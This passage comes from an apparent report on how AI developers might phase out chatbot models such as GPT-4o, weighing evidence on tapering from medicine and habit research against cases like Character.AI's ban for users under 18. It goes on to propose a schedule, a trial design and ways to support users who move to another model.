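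Most of those stopping took half their usual dose for a month, then half doses and placebos on alternate days for another month, and then only placebos. Over the year, 56% of the group that stopped relapsed, compared with 39% of the group that continued. After twelve weeks, the group that stopped averaged 3.1 new or worse withdrawal symptoms, compared with 1.3 in the group that continued. In the group that stopped, 44% said they felt worse than at their last assessment, compared with 21% in the other group.

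By the end of the year, the two groups' average depression scores were almost the same. That could mean the early distress was mostly withdrawal and had passed. But 39% of the group that stopped had gone back to taking an antidepressant prescribed by their own doctor, which could also explain the similar scores.

ANTLER shows that a two-month taper doesn't make stopping safe for everyone, but it didn't test the kind of taper that Horowitz and Taylor propose. By the formula above, 10 mg of citalopram still gives an occupancy of about 71%, and participants went from that dose every other day to none. The trial also had no group that stopped abruptly, so it can't show whether its taper helped. Only 6% of the people invited responded, and those who took part already felt ready to consider stopping, so other patients might do worse. Still, 44% of those who stopped got through the year without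 a relapse, so many people on long-term treatment can probably manage without it.

### How common withdrawal symptoms are

The best-known estimate comes from *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024), which pooled 79 studies with 21,002 patients. At least one symptom affected 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant and 17% of those who stopped a placebo, which can't cause physical withdrawal. In trials that included both groups, the difference was only 8 percentage points. Severe symptoms affected 2.8% of people after stopping an antidepressant and 0.6% after stopping a placebo.

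Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, think these figures are too low. In most of the studies, researchers recorded only the symptoms that patients happened to mention. Participants had also taken the drugs for less than six months on average, whereas many people in ordinary care take them for years. Moncrieff and colleagues found that 55% of patients had symptoms in the five studies that asked about withdrawal systematically. But those studies included 601 people in total, and the 95% interval ran from 31% to 81%.

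In *Double counting, double standards*, Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) reply that this reanalysis left out about 97% of the patients and all of the placebo results. They point to a trial in which 44% of people reported symptoms on a withdrawal questionnaire after stopping a placebo. They admit to one counting error but say that the overall estimate is still 31% after their critics' corrections.

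Without a placebo group, researchers count ordinary headaches and bad nights as antidepressant withdrawal. But trials of people who took a drug for three months can't show what happens after ten years. In a patient survey that Horowitz cites, 28% of people who had taken antidepressants for under three months reported withdrawal, compared with 67% of those who had taken them for more than three years. But people who had trouble stopping were probably more likely to answer, and Baethge and colleagues note that three meta-analyses found no statistically significant link between withdrawal and length of treatment.

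For patients who have taken antidepressants only briefly, severe withdrawal seems to be uncommon. Even so, 2.8% of a million people is 28,000.

### Which way of stopping works best

A network meta-analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in December 2025 compared the main ways of stopping antidepressants, using 76 randomised trials of 17,379 people whose depression or anxiety had fully or partly lifted. This kind of analysis combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. If one trial compares A with B and another B with C, researchers can estimate how A compares with C, provided the trials are similar enough. The Mental Elf's *Stopping antidepressants safely* gives the results as relative risks of relapse, where 1 is the risk after stopping abruptly.

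| Approach | Relative risk of relapse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose plus psychological support | 0.40 | 0.26–0.61 |
| Usual dose alone | 0.51 | 0.46–0.58 |
| Taper of more than four weeks plus psychological support | 0.52 | 0.38–0.72 |
| Reduced dose, continued | 0.62 | 0.42–0.92 |

If 40 in 100 people relapsed after stopping abruptly, about 21 would relapse after a slow taper with support, almost the same number as if they had stayed on the drug. The support was a structured course of psychological therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Neither a slow taper without support nor an abrupt stop with support was clearly better than an abrupt stop without it. Even tapers of more than twelve weeks helped only when people also had support.

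Several experts warned against relying too much on the headline result. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, Sameer Jauhar of Imperial College London noted that the result depends on trials with less than 5% of the total sample. In the groups that combined a slow taper with therapy, between about a quarter and over half of the participants were still taking antidepressants or had restarted them, which may partly explain these groups' low relapse rate.

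The review provides little evidence about withdrawal itself because the trials measured it poorly. Withdrawal-related effects appeared slightly more often in people who continued their antidepressants, which suggests that researchers were counting side effects or everyday complaints as withdrawal. The four-week cutoff between fast and slow was also arbitrary. The review gives good reason to combine a taper with therapy where possible, but it can't show what the steps should be or whether hyperbolic tapers work better than others.

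### Benzodiazepines: the clearest case for tapering

Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam, reduce anxiety and help people sleep by strengthening the brain's main calming signal. The brain adapts by responding less to that signal. If someone who has taken these drugs daily for a long time stops abruptly, the brain becomes overactive, which can cause seizures and sometimes death. Doctors can't ethically assign such patients to stop suddenly to see how much tapering the dose helps, so the case for tapering rests largely on clinical experience.

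The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2025), from the American Society of Addiction Medicine and nine other professional bodies, recommends starting with dose cuts of 5–10% every two to four weeks and generally not exceeding 25% every two weeks. If each cut were 10% of the original dose, stopping would take ten cuts over about four to eight months.

The guideline attaches several conditions:

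- Doctors shouldn't abruptly stop the drug in anyone who is likely to be physically dependent on it.
- They should taper when the risks of continuing outweigh the benefits, and should plan the taper with the patient.
- They should adjust the pace to the patient's response, which may mean pausing.
- They should offer psychological treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, alongside the taper.
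- Patients at risk of severe withdrawal may need to start the taper in hospital.

Few good trials compare one tapering pace with another, so many of the recommendations are expert consensus. The danger of stopping abruptly is well established, but there is little evidence that cutting the dose by 10% every two weeks is better than, say, 15% every three.

### Opioids: when the taper itself may do harm

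Opioids relieve pain, but they can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. As overdose deaths rose in the United States, many doctors reduced the doses of patients who had taken opioids for years, sometimes against the patients' wishes. Several large studies have since linked these reductions to serious harm.

In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids*, Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied the insurance records of 113,618 Americans who had taken a stable, fairly high dose of opioids for a year. About a quarter then had their dose reduced by at least 15%. After a taper began, patients had 9.3 emergency visits or hospital admissions for overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose was not reduced. For mental health crises, such as suicide attempts, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Faster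 tapers were associated with higher rates of both.

The patients whose doses were reduced may already have been at higher risk. A doctor may reduce the dose because a patient seems depressed or has started misusing the drug, and either problem could lead to a crisis even without a taper. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for what the insurance records showed, but such records often omit a doctor's reasons. Counting withdrawal together with overdose also makes the first result hard to interpret, because a taper can cause withdrawal directly.

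*Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton et al., 2022) partly addresses this problem by comparing 19,377 patients with themselves before and after a taper began. In the second year after the taper began, their rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher than before, and their rate of mental health crises was 52% higher. Lasting differences between patients can't explain these increases. But if a patient's life was getting much worse just as the doctor began to reduce the dose, the taper would still look like the cause.

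Larochelle and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*. They analysed the records of 199,836 people with no sign of opioid misuse, imitating a randomised trial as closely as possible. After eleven months, an estimated 0.96% of people on a stable dose would have had an overdose or a suicidal event, compared with 1.10% of those who tapered, a difference of about one or two cases per 1,000 people. The estimate for stopping abruptly was 1.02%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from the other two.

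Tapering opioids therefore seems to carry some risk, though probably less than the most alarming figures suggest. These studies also don't show that gradual reduction is safer than a sudden stop. They more likely show that reducing the dose can be dangerous when the pain or distress the drug was treating is still there.

American policy changed as this evidence accumulated. In 2019 the FDA warned doctors about the harm sudden opioid withdrawal could cause. In 2022 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its 2016 guideline, which some insurers and clinics had treated as a strict limit on doses. The CDC now advises doctors to weigh the risks of tapering against those of continuing, to agree on any taper with the patient, and not to stop opioids abruptly unless there is a threat to life. For people who have taken opioids for a year or more, it suggests reducing the dose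 by 10% a month or more slowly.

### Smoking: when quitting outright works better

Nicotine causes physical dependence, and *Gradual Versus Abrupt Smoking Cessation* (Lindson-Hawley et al., 2016) tested whether cutting down first helps smokers quit. In this randomised trial of 697 adult smokers in England, one group cut its smoking by three-quarters over the two weeks before a set quit day, while the other smoked as usual until that day. Four weeks after the quit day, 39% of the gradual group and 49% of the abrupt group were still not smoking. After six months, the figures were 15.5% and 22%.

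Some people in the gradual group never seriously tried to quit on quit day, which accounts for part of the difference. Cutting down also takes repeated effort, since a person who allows themselves five cigarettes a day has to keep deciding not to have a sixth.

Participants knew which group they were in, and the gradual group had only two weeks to cut down. Everyone wore nicotine patches before the quit day and had patches, other nicotine products and counselling afterwards. The abrupt group therefore stopped smoking at once but kept getting nicotine, which is quite different from stopping a benzodiazepine overnight.

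Other trials suggest that the advantage of quitting abruptly is less general. In a Cochrane review, *Smoking reduction interventions for smoking cessation* (2019), Lindson and colleagues pooled 22 trials with 9,219 people and found that quitting gradually and quitting abruptly worked about equally well. People who quit gradually were 1.01 times as likely to succeed as those who quit abruptly (95% interval 0.87–1.17). A smoker can reasonably choose either, but these trials don't support the idea that quitting gradually is always gentler and therefore better.

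### Smartphones and social media

Trials of reducing phone and social media use can show whether cutting down works better than giving up when the habit involves no drug. In *Finding the "sweet spot" of smartphone use* (2023), Brailovskaia and colleagues randomly assigned 619 people in Germany to give up their smartphones for a week, use them for an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Four months later, those who had given up their phones were using them 38 minutes a day less than before the experiment, and those who had cut down were using them 45 minutes less. Both groups reported better wellbeing, but the improvements were more stable among those who had cut down.

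The difference in use is only seven minutes a day, and participants knew what they were testing and reported on their own wellbeing. The people cutting down were also learning to use their phones a bit less, not tapering towards zero, and a small reduction is probably easier to keep up than a week without a phone.

Trials of social media have mostly tested one approach at a time. *No More FOMO* (Hunt et al., 2018) asked some of 143 American students to limit three apps to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, their loneliness and depressive symptoms had fallen more than those of students who used the apps as usual. In an experiment with about 1,660 people, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved slightly, and several weeks after the payments ended they still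 used Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group.

In these trials, stopping all at once didn't generally make people miserable, and some discovered they needed the service less than they had thought. But all the participants had volunteered and knew they could have their phones or accounts back within weeks, so the trials are weak evidence of how people react when they lose something permanently and against their will.

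### Consent and support

People rarely stop a drug just because a doctor advises them to. *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care* (Kaylor-Hughes, Coe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial in which doctors advised patients to stop antidepressants that they no longer seemed to need. About half did not accept the advice, and 6% of the advised group stopped, compared with 8% of patients who received no such advice. *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* (2026) notes that patients often hesitate because they are afraid of withdrawal.

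People can taper much more successfully when they choose to do it and control the pace. In *Patient-Centered Prescription Opioid Tapering in Community Outpatients With Chronic Pain*, Darnall and colleagues (2018) worked with 68 volunteers who could pause or stop their taper at any time. After four months, the median dose among the 51 who remained had fallen by almost half, and their pain had not increased significantly. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the 17 who left may have done worse. But its results differ so much from those of the large opioid studies that choice could plausibly be part of the reason.

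Giving people control over a taper also makes it safer because they can correct mistakes. NICE advises that the person taking the antidepressant should lead the pace, and that withdrawal symptoms should be gone or tolerable before the next cut. Horowitz recommends going back to the last comfortable dose if symptoms become severe, according to Psychiatric News' *To Minimize Medication Withdrawal, Taper Slowly*. Even a slow schedule doesn't let people wait or return to an earlier dose if its dates are fixed.

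Still, what people prefer isn't always what works best for them. In the 2016 smoking trial, about half the participants said beforehand that they would rather quit gradually. They were less likely to succeed than the others whichever method they were given, and they did no better with the method they preferred. There is good reason to get someone's consent before using a method, but their consent doesn't prove that it will help.

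Gradual stopping has the clearest advantage when the body has adapted to a drug and a sudden stop is dangerous, as with benzodiazepines. It probably also helps people who have taken antidepressants for a long time, provided they have psychological support and the last dose reductions are small enough. It has no clear advantage when the main task is to break a habit, and each reduced dose or rationed cigarette can become another struggle. If people still need what they are losing, as many patients in chronic pain do, a slower schedule mostly postpones the problem unless they get a replacement. Nobody has shown that the body adapts to a chatbot as it does to benzodiazepines, so the evidence on support and control is probably more relevant to chatbot users than any particular size of reduction.

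## Planning a gradual phase-out of a model

A developer planning a phase-out, or withdrawal in stages, first has to decide what to reduce, because a chatbot model has no obvious equivalent to the dose a doctor lowers when tapering a drug. The developer also has to ask whether reducing it would make losing the model any easier for users, which depends on why they find the loss hard.

### What a dose of a model could be

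A developer could wind down access to a model like GPT-4o in at least four ways.

| What the developer changes | What the user gets | Closest medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or messages per day | Less of the same model | A taper |
| Features, such as voice, memory or role-play | A different and usually worse chatbot | Changing what is in the pill |
| Share of conversations that the successor handles | Less of the old model and more of the new one | Lowering one drug while raising another |
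| Time with both models available | The same as before, unless they choose to switch | A longer notice period |

A shrinking daily time limit is the closest equivalent to tapering a drug, but hours of conversation aren't interchangeable the way milligrams are. Suppose someone talks to GPT-4o for two hours a day, including 30 minutes about their day before bed. If the limit falls to one hour and then to 30 minutes, they will probably keep the bedtime talk and give up everything else. Their use would fall by three-quarters, but they would still lose the part they would miss most all at once when the model is retired. A limit suits work even less, because a translator who runs out of time halfway through a chapter still has to finish it.

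Removing features changes the chatbot itself. When Replika took away erotic role-play in 2023, many users felt they had lost their companion, though the app was still running.

A developer could instead move a growing share of conversations to the successor, say 10% in the first month and 50% in the third. Users would get practice with the new model without talking any less. But they would find it unsettling not to know which model was answering. Lai cites a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". This method seems acceptable only if the app labels every reply with the model that wrote it and users choose which conversations to move.

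Keeping both models available gives users a longer notice period, but it tapers use only for people who decide to cut down. Subscribers had about six months in which they could choose either GPT-4o or a newer model, and many may have used that time to switch. Those who stayed with GPT-4o went from full use to none on 13 February 2026.

### Whether a slow ending would ease the loss

If people adapted to chatbots as the brain adapts to benzodiazepines, they would feel bad after stopping, recover over days or weeks, and suffer less if they stopped slowly. Do and colleagues found something like the first two effects in online forums, where signs of stress jumped after a disruption and then faded. But grief and annoyance also fade, so the pattern could have other causes. Testing whether stopping slowly reduces the suffering would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done it.

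Individual accounts can't settle the matter either. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban* describes a 14-year-old in Florida who had fallen in love with a chatbot and became despondent when his mother took away his phone. After he died by suicide, she interpreted his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. He had lost his phone as well as the chatbot, and one case can't show how much each loss contributed.

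If losing a companion is more like a bereavement, a slow ending could make it worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues apply the idea of ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. A companion available for 40 minutes a day this week and 20 next week fits that description. They also draw on a theory that people who grieve well alternate between facing the loss and attending to the rest of their lives. A shrinking time limit could interfere with this by reminding people of the loss every day. However, psychologists developed these ideas for human relationships, and the study didn't test a phase-out.

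Users who stand to lose a working routine most need a new one in place before the old one stops. Time with both models helps them develop it, but rationing the old model doesn't.

Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a short overlap, partly to help people transfer their attachment to the new model. That is plausible, but Naito studied an abrupt switch and had no gradual one to compare it with.

Who controls the pace may matter more than the pace itself. Lai reviews research on software updates suggesting that people adapt better when they can opt in, and tend to resist or look for workarounds when a company openly takes away a freedom. A compulsory daily limit takes something away every day, so a limit that users set for themselves might help even if the same limit would only annoy them when a company imposed it.

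The evidence so far favours giving people who use a model for work a generous overlap with its replacement, and giving users who are attached to it a clear end date and control over how they spend the remaining time. Compulsory limits on use are hard to justify unless the amount of use is itself harmful, for example because people are losing sleep.

### Character.AI's phase-out for users under 18

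The clearest real example of a shrinking limit comes from Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters that other users have created. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with characters by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would gradually shrink to zero, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Adults kept their access, so this wasn't the retirement of a model, but the effect on a teenager attached to a character was much the same. The ban covered about 10% of the platform's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

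The company said it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". At least two teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the platform, and Fortune (2025) linked the ban to lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits and cited new research on the risks of chatbots. The day before the announcement, two US senators had said they would introduce a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

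The first limit of two hours a day may have changed nothing for a typical teenager, since the platform's daily users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes on it, according to TIME. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, cites reports of teenagers spending as long as seven hours a day there. A teenager like that would have lost five hours, or 71% of their use, on the first day of the limit and the rest within four weeks. That first cut is many times larger than doctors recommend when tapering benzodiazepines, and the heaviest users faced the steepest drop. The company could have avoided this by setting each limit as a share of the person's usual time.

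Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided 'Stories' Experience* mentions that Character.AI gave brief grace periods to "select power users". The extra time may have made the ban less abrupt for them, but it also let the teenagers whose use was probably the most worrying keep chatting for longer.

The company apologised, told users about the change in the app, on its blog and in forums, and gave them time to download their conversations. Even so, one teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," and 13-year-old Olga Lopez spoke of losing "the memories I had with these bots", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025). Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who call the ban much needed, report that several users described the ban as "absolute hell". Earlier safety measures had already driven away much of the platform's under-18 audience, so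 the teenagers who remained in October may have been unusually attached.

Two experts questioned whether the company was moving slowly enough. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that some teenagers might be at risk of self-harm if they lost their companions too quickly. She asked California's health department to alert parents. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for families, told KQED that the time limits were better than going "cold turkey" but that a more gradual process would be safer. Their worries are sensible, but no study had compared a slower phase-out with a faster one.

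No one seems to have published an evaluation since, either. The closest study is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which covers teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots. It found that broad age restrictions had particularly serious consequences for those who used chatbots to cope. Some users objected that companies were treating sexual content as the only issue and removing emotional and creative support along with it. The study relied on people's own accounts and didn't measure how they fared before and after a ban.

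A proper evaluation would also have to find out whether the teenagers kept using chatbots, on Character.AI or elsewhere. Anand acknowledged that some might move to other chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that it was easy to sign up to Character.AI with a false age, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts about the new age checks. A teenager who seemed fine in December might have adjusted to life without the chatbot or found another way to use one.

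### A firm date or a flexible one

OpenAI probably taught users that protest works when it brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, and gave them a reason to keep hoping after the final removal. Restoring the model was reasonable, since OpenAI had given no notice, but restoring it without an end date was a mistake. If OpenAI had said on the same day that the model would stay until 13 February 2026, subscribers would have had the same access but about six months' notice instead of 15 days.

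Character.AI set a firm date for ending teenagers' access to chat but was less clear about whether the change was permanent. Anand said a backlash wouldn't change the decision, but he told TIME he was "pretty sure" the company would bring chat back for teenagers once the technology was safer. He may have been right to be candid, but a teenager could easily have taken his remark as a reason to wait for chat to return.

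A company in financial trouble may be unable to set a shutdown date. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid. Seven weeks later, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it announced that it had a winning bidder and that the platform would keep operating. During those weeks, adults who relied on the platform couldn't know whether to prepare for it to close. Even without a date, the company could have tried to guarantee a minimum period of notice before any shutdown.

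The main argument for a flexible retirement date is that developers make mistakes. The successor may be bad at something that thousands of people need, and keeping to a date just to look consistent would be foolish. A developer can allow for this by publishing at the start what could delay the retirement, for how long, and when it will decide. It should bring the date forward only for safety reasons. The number of complaints shouldn't count as a reason for delay, but the developer should still read them because they may reveal a fault that justifies one.

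### A six-month schedule

The schedule below is illustrative and has not been tested. It is for a developer retiring a general chat model at the end of the sixth month, when the model is not harming people. Users choose their group by answering a short question about how they use the model, and they can change their answer at any time. This way, the developer doesn't have to read anyone's conversations, and people who are attached to the model and also use it for work can get both kinds of help.

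| Month | Light users | People with workflows | Strongly attached users | What the developer measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See the end date; new chats open in the successor | Get an email with the end date and can send one request to both models | See the end date in the chat, in a message from the company | How many people have seen the notice; mood and reliance at the start |
| 2 | No change | Get a list of known differences between the models | Can set themselves a daily limit and lift it whenever they like | Which tasks fail on the successor |
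| 3 | Find the old model under settings instead of in the main menu | Can rehearse for a day without the old model | Can try the successor in a separate conversation | Mood and reliance again; how many people cut rehearsals short |
| 4 | Get a reminder if they still use the old model | Can rehearse for a week | Can choose their own last day, up to the end date | Mood and reliance again; share of tasks still failing |
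| 5 | See the final date | See the final date and get help with tasks that still fail | See the final date and can ask to talk to a person | Unfinished projects; requests for help |
| 6 | Lose the old model on the final date | Lose the old model on the final date | Keep full access until the final date | Mood and work two weeks and three months after the end |

Under this schedule, users keep access until the end date unless they choose to leave earlier. The rehearsals let them find out what will break while they can still go back. The company sends the end-date message because it would be cruel to have a companion announce its own departure, and some users would try to talk it out of leaving.

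The final date should fall on an ordinary working day, when support staff are available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on a Friday, the day before Valentine's Day, which was poor timing for people who thought of it as a partner.

The developer would publish rules like these in the first month. The numbers are again only examples.

| What the developer finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the end of month 4, more than 10% of the tasks people have tested still fail on the successor | Delays the end by 60 days, once, and fixes the commonest failures |
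| In two surveys in a row, the share of attached users who feel much worse is at least 3 percentage points higher than among similar users of a model that is staying | Drops any step that seems to be causing distress, offers more human help and asks an outside clinician to review the plan |
| Several credible reports link a step in the phase-out to a risk of suicide or self-harm | Pauses that step within a day, contacts the people concerned where it can, and doesn't resume until the clinician agrees |
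| A petition or a wave of complaints reveals no new problem | Replies publicly and keeps the date |

The 3-point threshold is useful only if enough people answer the survey. Suppose 5% of users normally say they feel much worse than they did a month earlier. With 500 replies from each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 2.7 points. With 100 replies from each, the figure rises to about 6 points, so a 3-point difference would mean very little. A developer with few attached users should rely more on talking to them than on the survey.

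Whether to slow the phase-out when users are distressed depends on why they are distressed. If they are upset because the successor can't do their work, more time will help once the developer starts fixing it. If they are upset because the model is going away, a delay may only give them another two months of dread. In that case it makes more sense to improve the support and keep the date, unless the clinician thinks ending access would put people in danger.

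### A trial of abrupt and staged withdrawal

A developer that is going to retire a model anyway could find out whether stages help by randomly assigning volunteers to different endings. Everyone would hear about the retirement 16 weeks ahead, and the trial would have four groups:

- **Abrupt:** full access until the end date.
- **Staged:** full access for eight weeks, then a daily limit of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of each person's usual use, for two weeks each.
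- **Self-paced:** full access until the end date, with an optional limit that people can change or lift.
- **Delayed:** full access for three months longer than everyone else.

If the staged group did better than the abrupt group, that would be good evidence for tapering. If only the self-paced group did better, the more likely explanation would be that users had control over the pace. The delayed group would show how people's moods changed over the same months while they still had the model, although they too would know it was being retired.

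Researchers would ask participants about their mood every week, from the announcement until six months after the end date. They would have to add up all the distress over that time, because a staged ending might spread it out without reducing it:

total distress = sum over all weeks of (that week's score − the person's usual score)

Suppose users who lose the model abruptly score 10 points above their usual distress level for four weeks, a total of 40 point-weeks. If users in a staged phase-out score 4 points above their usual level for 12 weeks, their total is 48. The staged group has a lower peak but more distress overall. The researchers should report both the peak and the total, since a high peak may be more dangerous even if it is brief.

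Results for people who use the model for work should be separate and based on hours lost and failed tasks. All participants should report how much they use other chatbots. The developer would also have to keep the old model and its successor unchanged throughout. Naito limited the study of GPT-4o's removal to 48 hours partly because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without saying so, which would have made later reactions impossible to interpret.

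The trial would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two groups, one-fifth of a standard deviation in scores. If a quarter dropped out, it would have to recruit about 525 per group, or 2,100 across four groups. Recruiting that many is feasible for a popular model, but the sample would be far too small to study rare crises. If a staged ending halved the share of people who had a crisis from 1% to 0.5%, the trial would need about 4,700 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

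An independent ethics committee should approve the trial, and outside researchers should run it and hold the data, because the developer would save money if abrupt endings proved harmless. Participants should be able to leave at any time and get the same access as users outside the trial. A separate safety board should be able to stop the trial if one group did much worse. Consent is also a problem, because people desperate to keep the model may join just for a one-in-four chance of three more months. The researchers could reduce that incentive by choosing the delayed group from all eligible users before inviting anyone, and asking its members only to answer surveys.

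The researchers couldn't ethically remove a model without warning, as OpenAI did in August 2025, to measure the harm. They would probably also have to exclude people in a mental health crisis, who may need the findings most. Results for adults might not apply to teenagers. A company that had to end teenagers' access anyway could compare two reasonable phase-out schedules, with consent from the teenagers and their parents, but many parents don't know that their children use these chatbots.

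## Helping users move to something else

Users of a retired model end up with a newer model, another company's chatbot or no chatbot at all, however slowly the developer withdraws it. Transition support means the tools, information and human help that make this change easier. So far, companies have mainly offered settings and written advice.

### Trying the successor early

Users can compare two models only while both are running, so developers have to help them do this before the old one is retired. On its help page about adapting to new models, Anthropic advises people to start trying newer ones as soon as it announces a deprecation, using the kinds of prompts and conversations that matter most to them.

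A translator, for instance, could put old passages through both models and compare the drafts. It takes more passages than people might expect. If the new model handles one passage in ten badly, five passages have only a 41% chance of revealing the problem, while twenty have an 88% chance:

chance of seeing at least one bad draft = 1 − 0.9^(number of passages)

Anthropic also suggests ways to make a newer model behave more like the old one. Users can turn on memory, let Claude search their past chats, and set up a project with its own instructions and background documents. Because people often can't say what they liked about a model, it suggests asking Claude to read the conversations they valued most and write instructions for itself. This is good advice for a translator, who can correct the instructions and use them with another company's model.

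Before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6, Anthropic interviewed the model about its use and retirement, in a trial run of the process the company later used for Opus 3. The model's answers about its own retirement were mostly neutral, but they included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic published the help page in response. The request was sensible, though customers could have told the company the same thing.

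Anthropic admits that its suggestions "can only go so far" towards replicating a particular model. The suggestions also leave most of the work to users, who first have to find the page. A developer could instead build the comparison into the app.

### What memory and tone settings carry over

Memory carries over facts, such as the name of someone's sister or the style a publisher wants, but not the old model's way of using them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a person with "an entire AI family" on GPT-4o, who realised that the GPT-5 versions would have all the memories but "wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with". For someone like that, a successor that remembers everything may make the change more obvious.

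Tone settings, such as the warmth control that OpenAI offered GPT-4o's users, are easier to use than custom instructions because people don't have to describe what they want.

Warmth controls don't change what the model is willing to do. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces some complaints about GPT-5.2 to guardrails that OpenAI added to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship people had with GPT-4o. One user wrote, "Every model can say, 'I love you.' But most are just saying it." A warmth control is unlikely to satisfy that person. The company should tell users which differences they can adjust and which are deliberate. Otherwise, users may spend weeks looking for a setting that doesn't exist.

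### Whether the successor is a fair substitute

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* tests the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The researchers scripted 14 conversations with ten user messages each. Eight dealt with mental health problems, such as panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six resembled conversations with a companion. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six scales, using criteria that a clinical psychologist had designed. These are the average scores on three of the scales:

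| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | Yes (p = 0.115) |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Unlikely (p = 0.001) |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |

The two models differed much more in some conversations than they did on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for noticing a crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, however, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

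The researchers offer two speculative explanations for why users found the newer models cold if empathy didn't change. GPT-4o may have been less consistent, with people remembering its best moments and overlooking its failures. The researchers also suspect that its habit of sending people to a doctor came across as caring. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, however, and o4-mini's varied more than either. Yet o4-mini never became a favourite, which the researchers attribute to how few ordinary users talked to it.

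The study is weak evidence that users were wrong. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to show. The researchers also instructed every model to "be warm", which may have hidden differences in their default warmth. They didn't check the automated scores against human ratings, and the first author founded the company that runs the scoring tool. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o were mostly moving to GPT-5.2, which the study didn't include. The test also used only ten scripted messages, which can't reproduce a year of shared history.

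The differences in safety are larger, though they rely on the same scoring. They suggest that someone who confides in a chatbot at a bad time may be safer with the newer model in one way and less safe in another. The researchers recommend that developers run tests like these whenever they replace a model. The tests in this study took only 210 conversations, so cost is not a good reason to skip them.

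A developer could also let users compare the two models blind. Volunteers would see 20 unlabeled pairs of replies, with one reply from each model, and choose the one they preferred in each pair. Someone with no preference would have only about a 2% chance of choosing the old model 15 or more times. If many volunteers chose it that often, the company should not call the successor equivalent. If few did, tone settings and time might be enough for most people, although someone can miss a particular companion even when they can't tell its replies from the successor's.

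### Saving conversations and saying goodbye

The companion app Dot shut down on 5 October 2025 after its two founders decided they wanted different things. The founders told users that many would "lose access to a friend, confidante, and companion" and that they wanted to give people time to say goodbye (Wilkins, *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy*). The start-up gave users about a month to save their chats, roughly twice as much notice as OpenAI gave GPT-4o's subscribers.

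An export lets people keep a record of something that mattered to them and protects their work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend open, readable formats, so people can still open the files when the app is gone. Besides chats, Dot kept structured memories about each user, with dates and notes on whether a task was finished, according to AI Engineer. A complete export would include such memories and any custom instructions, along with the conversations.

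A last conversation can be painful. When the maker of the Moxie robot announced that it was closing, owners posted videos of what might be their final goodbyes, and several showed children crying, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. It might still have been worse for those children if the robot had stopped answering one morning without a goodbye. No study compares people who said goodbye with people who didn't get the chance, so a company should let users say goodbye without pressuring them to.

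### Rebuilding a companion somewhere else

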